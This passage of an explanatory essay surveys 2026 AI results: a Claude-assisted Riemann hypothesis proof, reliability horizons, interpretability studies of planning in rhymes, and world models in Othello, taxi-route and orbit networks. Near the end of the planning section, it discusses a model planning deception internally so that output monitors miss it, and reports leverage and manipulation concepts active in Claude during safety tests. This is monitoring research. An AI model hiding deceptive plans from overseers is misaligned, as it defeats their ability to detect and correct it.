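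The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI released Lean versions of many of the proofs and promised more. OpenAI has acknowledged that the proofs nobody has formally checked may contain errors. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that an advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results, but International Business Times reports that the group did not endorse them. The International Business Times account is more plausible, because the group's job was to advise on how to publish.

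OpenAI also said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it did not publish the prompts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said that people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The strongest result so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found with an internal version of Claude and released on 20 November 2026. The Riemann zeta function starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and the values of s at which it equals zero govern how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all of these values have a real part of 1/2. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, too long for any person to read.

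A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. A proof this long might establish some easier statement instead, so they used two separate tools to compare its conclusion with the version of the hypothesis that specialists had already vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code, and checkers written by different teams in different programming languages accepted the result. Sutherland ran his own checks and found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

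The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing doesn't indicate doubt about the proof. The proof also establishes one of OpenAI's October claims, that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, whether or not OpenAI's own argument for it works.

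It is less certain how much of the reasoning was Claude's. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge chose the approach, and that Claude then took the argument into mathematics he had not fully mastered. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes his announcement, in which he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge works for Anthropic and was describing its product in the week of its stock market debut, so independent evidence would be welcome. But even on a cautious reading, Claude did a large part of the work on a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years.

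The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. Nobody can yet say whether it contains new concepts or resulted from a very long search through known techniques. New concepts would be evidence of a deeper ability than such a search.

### Reliability and open-ended work

One correct proof settles a conjecture, however many attempts failed before it, but in most work failures matter more. METR measures models' reliability, mostly on software tasks, with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-4's horizon was about three and a half minutes. By spring 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons longer than that.

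Horizons are much shorter at 80% reliability. In November 2025 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Some such gap is inevitable. If a model had the same small chance of going wrong in every minute of a task, the ratio between the two would be

ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 ≈ 3.1

On that assumption, Opus 4.5 should have had an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. The actual figure was less than a third of that, so besides making slips that build up with time, it must also have failed a fair number of tasks that a person would finish in under an hour. Marcus had complained about the same unevenness in 2023, on much easier tasks.

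The stricter measure is also improving quickly. The UK AI Security Institute calculated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that METR's 80% horizon was doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would double roughly seven more times between then and October 2028, when Hinton's five years end.

The time horizon covers tasks whose results a program or marking scheme can assess. Kirgis and colleagues tested more open-ended work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers, and the papers' original authors judged the results. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome.

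Two papers are a small sample, and researchers may judge a machine's attempt at their own project harshly. Both models are also older than those now leading the rankings. Still, this is the closest thing to a direct test of whether a model can decide what is worth trying and what the results mean. It came out just before the run of mathematical results, where someone else had usually posed the question and a proof was either valid or not.

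### The forecast with two years left

Hinton's forecast came true for contest mathematics in July 2025, when two companies' models matched the best few dozen students in the world. After the Riemann proof, it is hard to deny that the forecast came true for proving theorems too, although a mathematician chose the problem and the approach. Astra also matched ordinary people at learning unfamiliar games, as long as it could keep its earlier reasoning.

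This is not yet true of reasoning in general. In the Princeton riddle study, early-2026 models answering without extended reasoning did worse than people on riddles with the trick removed. A system that answers as if the trick were still there may be only a few months and one setting away from a system that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody has published a comparable test in which people and the newest models work for weeks on open-ended problems and the results are judged blind.

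The best-known sceptics have not changed their minds. Marcus disputed in September 2026 that Astra had reached general intelligence. ARC Prize agrees with him, but Hinton's forecast set a lower bar than general intelligence. LeCun still called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). His position is easier to defend for physical skills than for mathematics. Models have largely met Marcus's demand for flexible reasoning about new things in areas where a computer can check the result, so his demand for reliability is now the stronger part of his case.

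## Planning ahead inside the network: the rhyming couplet

The mathematical results of 2026 show what models can produce but little about how they produce it. In 2023, Bubeck and colleagues, who saw "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4, argued in the same paper that it could not plan ahead because it produced text one word at a time. This was one of the best-known claims of that year about how the model worked.

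The researchers gave GPT-4 tasks that require knowing the end before starting. One was to write a short poem whose last sentence repeats the words of the first in reverse order and is still grammatical. The first sentence therefore has to be grammatical in both directions, but GPT-4 wrote an ordinary one and so ended with nonsense. Another task started from 9 × 4 + 6 × 6 = 72 and asked which single number on the left to change to make the total 99. If 6 × 6 stays, the other product has to be 63, so the 4 must become a 7. GPT-4 got this wrong. It also miscounted the prime numbers between 150 and 250, but found all 18 when told to list them first.

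These failures were real, but the explanation for them is less certain. People also speak one word at a time, and they often know how a sentence will end before they start it. A language model might do something similar inside the network before it produces a word, but Bubeck's team could not check this because they could see only GPT-4's output.

### How a network could prepare for a later word

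Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, point out that the network carries only the text from one step of writing to the next. But at each step it computes an internal state for every position in the text, and later positions can draw on the states at earlier ones. The state at a line break depends only on the text up to that point, so it is the same at every step. If the network works out a rhyme there, it can use the result when choosing each word of the next line.

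Training can encourage the network to plan ahead, even though each prediction concerns only the next token. When the network predicts a rhyming word badly, the training algorithm adjusts all the calculations that contributed to the prediction, including those at earlier positions. An error at the end of a line can therefore teach the network to start preparing for the rhyme at the beginning of the line.

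Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine tested how much models prepare for later words in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024). A network might compute something that is useless for the current word because a later word will need it, which they called pre-caching. Alternatively, the information that helps with the current word might also happen to help with later ones, which they called breadcrumbs. To tell these apart, they trained some models so that errors on later words could not adjust the calculations at earlier positions. They found clear pre-caching on an artificial task. On ordinary text, their results pointed more towards breadcrumbs, although larger models did more pre-caching.

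### How researchers trace a model's steps

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published the best-known study of planning inside a commercial model, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al.). It examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company had released the previous October.

A single artificial neuron in such a network usually responds to many unrelated things, so watching neurons one by one explains little. The researchers looked instead for features, which are patterns of activity that each tend to stand for one concept, like the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge that Beckmann and Queloz discuss. To find them, they trained a second network to imitate parts of the first. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the equations for a simple version of this tool, called a transcoder:

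z = f(W₁h + b₁)

h′ = W₂z + b₂

The transcoder turns the input h of one of the network's layers into a long list z of feature strengths, then uses the list to predict the layer's output, h′. Training adjusts the W and b values so that the prediction is accurate while nearly all the numbers in z are zero. Because only a few features are active on any text, researchers can usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Anthropic's more elaborate version had 30 million features.

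The researchers replaced the original neurons with these features to make a "replacement model". For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the others and the final output. They drew the features as points and their effects as arrows in an attribution graph. They then removed the weak connections and grouped related features by hand.

Such a graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers strengthened or suppressed a group of features in Claude and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted. They chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects, which made it harder to fit the explanation to the result.

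### From Dallas to Austin

Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have identified the state as Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas, or it could have learned to associate the words "capital" and "Dallas" with "Austin".

The graph contained both routes. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The other was a shortcut that bypassed the intermediate step. Claude named other state capitals when the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, and gave answers that were not capitals when they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital.

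In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced the intermediate step. They took the features for California from a similar prompt about Oakland and put them in place of the Texas features while Claude was processing the prompt about Dallas. Claude answered "Sacramento". If the new features had merely made Californian words more likely, "Los Angeles" would have been at least as good an answer. Claude gave the capital, so the network must have combined the new state with the rest of the question. When the researchers substituted features for places that were not American states, they had to apply them more strongly to change the answer.

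Claude also handled an intermediate number this way. Given (4 + 5) × 3 in a line of computer code, it activated features for 4 + 5 that would normally promote the answer 9. Other features represented the multiplication still to be done, and the network used the 9 to reach 27. GPT-4's errors on unwritten arithmetic therefore do not show that networks of this kind can't hold an intermediate result. But these networks can do only a limited number of steps per token, because they have a fixed number of layers.

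According to Hanna and Ameisen, researchers have found circuits for such two-step facts that look similar to Claude's in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, so the evidence for this result comes from more than Anthropic's model.

### The carrot and the rabbit

In the rhyming experiment, the researchers gave Claude the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

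Lindsey and colleagues found important features at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The "it" at the end of the first line activated features for words with that sound, and these activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected Claude to improvise, writing most of the line without planning its ending, with features for the rhyme and the subject combining to produce "rabbit" only at the last moment.

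When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The final word changed, and the comparison with an animal also disappeared. The graph for the word "like" shows that the "rabbit" features had promoted features for making comparisons, so the planned rhyme influenced a word several places before it. The same intervention at any other position had no effect on the final word.

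The researchers also took features for "green" from another poem and inserted them at the line break, and Claude wrote a line ending in "green". They then inserted the features for "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended in the inserted word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, Claude wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

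The published examples are less convincing than the percentage. One of the "rabbit" lines ends in "a timid hare", which has the right meaning but the wrong word. In the new line of another poem, a bot named Claude "tried to be helpful and green", where the earlier words hardly prepare the reader for "green". Inserting a feature can only show that the network is able to use such a signal. Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence that Claude normally uses one, because the researchers weakened a signal that was already there.

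This result refutes the general argument in the "Sparks" paper, because a network can produce one word at a time and still choose its words to suit a later one. It does not show that GPT-4 planned ahead, because the experiment was on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which came out a year and a half after GPT-4, and nobody outside OpenAI can run it on GPT-4.

### What the method misses

Lindsey and colleagues examined one model in detail, and they report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even these cover a small fraction of what the network was doing. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Claude may not have planned, or the tool may have missed the features.

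The replacement model also makes mistakes. The researchers add the difference between its activity and Claude's as "error nodes", which keep the calculation accurate but have no interpretation. They also copy from Claude the pattern of which positions draw on which others, so a graph cannot show why the network used information from one word rather than another. For a prompt about opposites, the graph left out a crucial step, which worked by changing that pattern.

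Some of the checks are also weaker than they look. The interventions hold features at chosen values through part of the network, which guarantees that certain other features will respond as predicted. The researchers therefore gave most weight to changes in Claude's output, such as the Sacramento answer and the line about a powerful habit, because the method does not guarantee them.

*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) makes the more basic objection that outsiders cannot reproduce the result, because Claude's weights are secret and the tools are expensive. They can only look for the same kind of planning in models whose weights are public.

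### Rhymes in open models

The first attempt, reported in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025), found no planning. The researchers gave the carrot line to Gemma 2 2B, which continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as planning for a later word only if it favoured that word and if suppressing it removed the word, changed the next token, and changed at least one other token before the word. No feature met these criteria. One group of features for sounds and another for compulsion, as in "had to grab", combined to produce "habit" at the end. Anthropic's researchers had expected to find this kind of improvisation in Claude.

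The same model passed the test on some programming tasks, such as sorting a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. In Python, this takes an extra instruction containing the number 1, because Python counts positions from 0. Before the model wrote the comma that introduces this instruction, a feature promoting the "1" was already active. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed.

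Whether this counts as planning is debatable. The earliest such feature appeared at the word "sorted" in the first of the network's 26 layers, when the network had done little computation. It might reflect only a learned association between sorting and the code that often follows. The definition does not distinguish a strong learned association from a goal worked out for the specific problem.

Hanna and Ameisen define planning more strictly, with two conditions. An internal state must cause a particular word to appear later (forward planning), and it must also shape the words leading up to that word so that the word fits (backward planning). Their simplest test used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun.

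They tested five of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights. The largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the errors, because in a similar test with numbers, some of the smaller models could work out how many dogs remained but still wrote that there "are 1 dog". In the larger models, features for words such as "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Suppressing these features made "an" less likely where it was correct, and strengthening them corrected many errors.

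The same models planned much less in couplets. The largest began its second line with little preparation. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending caused it to retrieve the rhyming sound from the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen changed that sound, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while they normally rhyme about 60% of the time. But the words before the rhyme fit the new sound no better than the original words did, so the models had planned forward but not clearly backward. In a small minority of couplets, a feature prepared a short phrase, such as "in the night".

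Maar and colleagues studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights and reached a more favourable conclusion. They averaged a model's states at the end of many lines with one rhyme, did the same for a second rhyme, and used the difference to push a new line from the first rhyme towards the second. When the first line ended in "wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they pushed it towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", changing the words in the middle of the line as well as the rhyme.

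To test whether those words really led up to the rhyme, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model supply the last word again. Every model restored the original rhyme more often than chance, even without the first line to rhyme with. When a model had been pushed toward a new rhyme while writing the line, it restored that rhyme about as often as it restored the original rhyme in ordinary lines. The researchers concluded that this kind of planning is universal.

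That is good evidence that the words in the middle of a line lead towards its ending, but weaker evidence that models choose the ending before they start the line. In most of these models, the push worked only at the last word of the first line. Making the network's state at "wing" resemble its state at "light" may do little more than make the network treat the first line as though it had ended differently. A model could then write most of the second line without a chosen ending and turn towards the rhyme a few words before the end. In Gemma 2 9B, the components that carried the rhyme forward mattered mostly towards the end of the line.

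Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested this by examining the last word and the line break after it separately. They first trained simple classifiers to predict the coming rhyme from the network's state at the line break. This worked in the largest models of all three families they tested, so that state contained information about the rhyme. They then replaced the states at one position with those from a line with a different ending and counted how often the model switched to the new rhyme.

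| Model | Switched when the last word's states changed | Switched when the line break's states changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B used the information at the line break, as Claude had. The other models continued to rely on the word they had to rhyme with. Being able to read a future word from a network's state is therefore poor evidence of planning, because the network may never use that information. The experiment was small, with five pairs of lines and 20 attempts at each, but the gap between 67% and 2% is far too large to be due to chance.

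Size alone does not explain the difference. Llama has more than twice as many weights as Gemma 3 27B, and Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme at the line break in the much smaller Gemma 2 9B. Something in the design or training of some Gemma models probably matters, but neither study identifies it.

The results from open models support part of Hinton's case. Nainani and colleagues found planning in the version of Gemma trained only to predict text, although it did worse than the version with further training on tasks that needed planning. A network can therefore learn to prepare for later words through prediction alone, but not every network does, since several large models rhyme well by another method.

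### Unspoken steps in a later Claude model

In July 2026 Anthropic published a broader study of what a model holds internally without writing it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured how a small change in the network's state at one position would affect what it writes there and afterwards:

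J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the state in one of the middle layers, and h_final is the state in the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The average covers many positions in a thousand different prompts. Multiplying a state by J gives an estimate of the words that state tends to make the model write, now or later. The researchers averaged because a state might lead to a word in one context by accident, and they wanted states that favour the word in general.

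They call the set of states found this way the J-space. While Claude was counting to five, for instance, the J-space contained "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe another experiment, in which Claude had to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence. The J-space contained 9 and then 7.

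The researchers could also replace one of these concepts with another, as in the Dallas experiment. They replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Claude was reading a Spanish passage. Claude then identified the passage as French, gave "Bonjour" as the language's word for hello, and named the franc as the country's currency before the euro. Changing one state altered several answers that depended on it, as understanding in the sense of consistency requires. But when Claude continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, so the continuation evidently didn't depend on the same state.

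When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space, Claude could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning when it didn't write out the steps. This suggests that the intermediate steps in the Dallas example belong to a more general system, at least in this model. It also suggests why fluency is a poor guide to reasoning.

The tool only finds concepts that fit in a single token, and its results are mostly meaningless in the first third of the network's layers. Anthropic also did the research on its own model and invited the commentaries, but one commentator, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, reproduced some of the findings on an open model.

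### From a rhyme to a course of action

Planning a course of action means choosing a series of steps towards a goal, where each step affects what is possible next. A planner has to predict those effects, compare alternatives, and change the plan when something goes wrong. In a couplet, the ending is only a few words away, and nothing outside the poem changes as the model writes. Claude had two possible endings available and wrote towards one of them, which is at most a very small case of such planning. GPT-4's failure on disguised Blocksworld is still better evidence about whether GPT-4 could plan a course of action.

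Another argument is that no network of this kind could make long plans internally. Maar and colleagues cite Kambhampati's point that a system that spends the same time on every token cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own. This seems right for a single token, because a hard planning problem can need any amount of search and the network has a fixed number of layers. The argument does not apply to a model that writes down intermediate results, because each new token allows more computation. Long plans therefore probably depend on text the model can return to. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did far better at ARC Prize's games once it could keep its earlier reasoning.

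The open models do not seem to use a single planning ability for every task. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for choosing "an" and for finishing a couplet, and Maar and colleagues found that rhymes and answers to questions relied on different parts of the network. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only where planning improves their predictions enough to justify the capacity it uses.

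They also point out that ordinary training does little to encourage planning. If a network wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", training still supplies the correct "an" before the network predicts the next word, so it never has to continue from its own mistake. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own answers does have to, which may encourage more planning. These experiments are therefore worth repeating on reasoning-trained models, since results from small open models may not carry over.

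Internal planning matters for safety because people who monitor a model mostly read its output, and a system that planned a deception internally might leave no sign of it there. Hanna and Ameisen saw little complex planning of any kind in Qwen3. Gurnee and colleagues found concepts such as leverage and manipulation active in Claude's J-space during safety tests, sometimes when its output did not mention them, but an active concept does not by itself show a plan. To demonstrate a hidden plan, researchers would have to find states for several future steps and show that removing a later step changes the earlier ones, as removing "rabbit" changed the words that led up to it.

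## Internal models of the world: Othello boards, city maps and orbits

Hinton claimed that a language model learns how the world works by analysing human writing, which is a much larger claim than that it can plan a rhyme a few words ahead. In the *New Yorker* profile that Scanlan reprinted, Hinton compared the training text to a dragonfly larva that turns to soup and re-forms as a very different animal.

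Researchers call this kind of knowledge a world model, an internal representation of a situation's state and rules that a system uses to predict or act. Testing for one is hard in a model trained on internet text, because nobody can write down the full state of the world the text describes. Most researchers have therefore trained small networks on worlds they can describe exactly, such as a board game or a street map. These experiments show what learning to predict a sequence can produce, but they are only indirect evidence about GPT-4.

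### Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and one of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. To work out which moves are legal, a player has to know the current colour of discs that may have flipped several times.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network called Othello-GPT only on lists of Othello moves, such as C5 or E3. Each square was an arbitrary token, and nothing in the data described a board, two colours or any rules. After training on 20 million random games, the network's top prediction in new games was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The researchers then trained another copy, leaving out all games that began with a particular one of the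 four possible opening moves. On those games, which it could not have memorised, its top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time.

To test whether the network tracked the board, the researchers trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict from the network's internal state after each move whether each square was empty, black or white. A flexible probe might work out the board by itself from traces of the moves, so they also trained probes on a network with random weights. Those probes got at least 25% of squares wrong, while the best probe on the trained network got 1.7% wrong.

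This showed that the information was present, but not that the network used it. The researchers therefore changed the network's internal state, x, in small steps until the probe read a different board:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L measures how far the probe's reading is from the intended board, and α is the step size. Changing one disc from white to black should make a network that uses this board predict the moves that are legal with a black disc there. It did, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The average was even lower, at 0.06, on boards that no legal game could produce. The network's training games contained no such boards, so it could not have memorised which moves to play on them.

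Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the network's activity, got at least 20% of squares wrong when trained to label discs black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network instead records discs as "mine" or "yours" from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it is. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so no weighted sum can convert one description into the other. With "mine" and "yours" as labels, a linear probe read 99.6% of squares correctly, and the researchers could flip a disc on the network's internal board by adding a vector to the network's state. This strengthens the original result, because a linear probe is less able than a more complex one to work out the board itself.

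Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about halfway through a game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its internal board was complete. It may have had a shortcut for late positions, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. Editing the internal board still changed the network's moves at that stage, so it seems to have used both a world model and a shortcut.

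Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board's layout with up to 99% accuracy. Because they also trained the models on Othello moves, their results show that ordinary language model architectures can learn the board, but not that these models had already learned it from internet text.

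### Places and dates in Llama 2

The best-known evidence from models trained on ordinary text is about geography. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Meta's Llama 2 models the names of nearly 40,000 places around the world and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the model's internal state. With the largest model, the probes explained 91% of the variation in location for names not used in their training. They explained 84% of the variation in the death years of historical figures, but only 36% of the variation in location for places within New York City, many of them obscure.

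The map might have come from the probe rather than the model. If the model records only which country a place is in, a probe can learn roughly where each country is and put every French town in the middle of France. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Guessing would give 50%. For the largest model, leaving out a place's country raised this error from 7% to 16%. The probe tended to put the missing country's places in the right direction but not in the right position, which the researchers called weak evidence that the model itself represents location.

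They also warned that a model may contain information it never uses, as some of the rhyming models did. Beckmann and Queloz explain that this is to be expected because any network that compresses its training data well will have internal states that correlate with whatever produced the data. However, Gurnee and Tegmark also identified individual neurons that respond to place or date, and reported that simple interventions suggested the model uses them. Coordinates are still only part of a world model, since knowing where Paris is isn't enough to predict what happens if a bridge there closes.

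### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested something closer to that. They trained networks on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each example gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as north or south-west. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with the street lengths varied to imitate traffic, and a third from random drives.

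The first network found the shortest route for new starts and destinations 97% of the time. All three also passed the tests used on Othello-GPT. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and a probe could read the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time.

The researchers argued that predicting legal moves is too easy a test. In a version of Connect 4 with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, a program that keeps no record of the board and picks columns at random will nearly always make a legal move, because the columns are hardly ever full. They proposed a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same corner and have the same destination, a network with a proper map should allow exactly the same onward routes after both. They also forced the taxi to take random legal detours.

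| Training routes | Rides legal without detours | Detours on 1% of turns | On 10% | On 75% | Same onward routes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 10% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 5% |
| Random drives | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% | 50% |

The shortest routes averaged about 41 tokens, so if each turn had a 1% chance of a detour, roughly a third of rides would contain one. About a third of rides failed, so a single detour was usually enough to cause a failure.

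The researchers then drew the map that each network's routes implied, adding a false street only when a route could not fit the real ones. Even the network trained on random drives produced a tangled map, in which some streets that were supposed to run north-west headed east and others would have needed flyovers. When the researchers added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate as the network's, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the network's errors came from a wrong map rather than from mistakes in using a good one.

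### The map inside the network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal states of the network trained on random drives and came to a different conclusion. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect the taxi from these states in at least 90% of the cases when it was there. They then edited the state to put the taxi at a different intersection, one turn from its destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network chose the correct turn from the new intersection, which it never did without the edit.

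The network had also learned which streets connect the intersections. When the researchers inserted the state for one intersection and gave the network a turn to make, the state for the correct next intersection usually grew more than any other. A separate signal indicated the direction of the destination. Without it, the network still made legal turns but often failed to reach distant destinations.

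According to Beckmann and colleagues, the impossible streets appeared because the network had a good map but lost track of its location on it. The network stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. Late in a long ride, the pattern for the current intersection can become so weak that another one dominates, and the network makes a turn that would be legal somewhere else. The test made this more likely because its rides typically began 32 moves from the destination, compared with only 9 in training. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already limited its test rides to avoid planning over longer distances than in training. The explanation also weakens the 2024 comparison with random mistakes, because a network that has lost track of its location makes a different kind of mistake from one that occasionally errs at random.

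It is only part of the explanation, though. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, but success on a severe detour test rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%.

The same methods found much poorer maps in the two networks trained on shortest routes, where the researchers could reliably read only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections. So the 2024 verdict holds for these two networks, which were the best at finding short routes, but it is wrong or at least too harsh for the one trained on random drives. All three predicted legal turns nearly perfectly, so that score could not show which of them had a map.

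The difference seems to come from the training data. A network trained only on the best routes can predict them without learning the streets off those routes, while random drives go everywhere. More data of the same kind did not help much. The network trained on routes with traffic had ten times as many routes as the one trained on plain shortest routes, yet it handled detours even worse. The pattern was similar in Othello. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of moves with other legal ones, the network trained on random games still finished 97% of games legally, while one trained on championship games, of which there were far fewer, finished only 5% legally.

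Human writing is probably more like the championship games, because people rarely describe pointless actions and their results. But it also contains mistakes, arguments and fiction, so it covers more than the best routes. The small networks cannot show how much that variety helps a model learn about the world.

### Orbits without forces

A network can also learn the state of a small world without learning the laws behind it. Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be from the shape of its orbit, without knowing why it moved that way. Isaac Newton later explained the orbit by a force between two bodies of masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

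F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses do not cover.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the positions of simulated planets until it could accurately predict orbits in solar systems it had not seen. They then fine-tuned it on a few examples of the force on a planet. If the network had already learned something like Newton's law, these should have been enough for it to predict the other forces, but its predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted the predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravity that varied between data sets. The training data ran to as much as 20 billion tokens, according to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), so too little training is unlikely to be the reason.

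The network predicted orbits very well without learning Newton's law of gravity, which counts against Hinton's claim that accurate prediction forces a network to understand. However, the task hardly required that law. The researchers left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an ellipse and Kepler's method would have been enough. Training a network to predict how planets disturb each other's orbits might bring it closer to learning Newton's law.

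The fine-tuning test can also miss information that a network represents. Vafa and colleagues applied it to Othello by giving boards arbitrary labels and fine-tuning networks on a few of them. The networks tended to extend a label to other boards with the same legal moves, instead of treating each board as distinct. Yet Othello-GPT demonstrably represents the board and uses that representation. The taxi network suggests an explanation, because it gave intersections with the same legal turns similar but distinguishable internal states. A network like that could represent its exact position and still generalise from a few examples as if only the available moves mattered.

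### Arithmetic by partial rules

Arithmetic allows a similar test in actual language models, because addition has a compact general method that a model could learn. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Nikankin and colleagues, argues that language models instead use a "bag of heuristics", a large number of partial rules that each make certain answers more likely. One neuron, for example, favours results between 4 and 6 and answers that fit the pattern 005.

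Such rules can give an exact answer when enough of them apply at once. For 47 + 28, one rule might favour answers that end in 5, because the last digits are 7 and 8, and another might favour answers in the seventies. Only 75 satisfies both, so the model can reach the right sum without carrying a digit.

This result doesn't fit either side's account well. The rules are more than a list of memorised sums, because they can combine to answer sums the model has never seen, but they fall far short of the single procedure that Nanda's small network learned for clock addition. Such rules would also tend to fail when the conventions change, which may be why GPT-4 was so much worse at adding in base 9.

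### Large language models tested directly

In the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on puzzles about three people in three seats, which did not require access to the model's internal states. The statements "A is in seat 2" and "B is two seats away from C" allow the same arrangements, because both put B and C in the end seats. A model that works out the arrangements should therefore give the same answer after either statement when asked whether B could be in seat 1.

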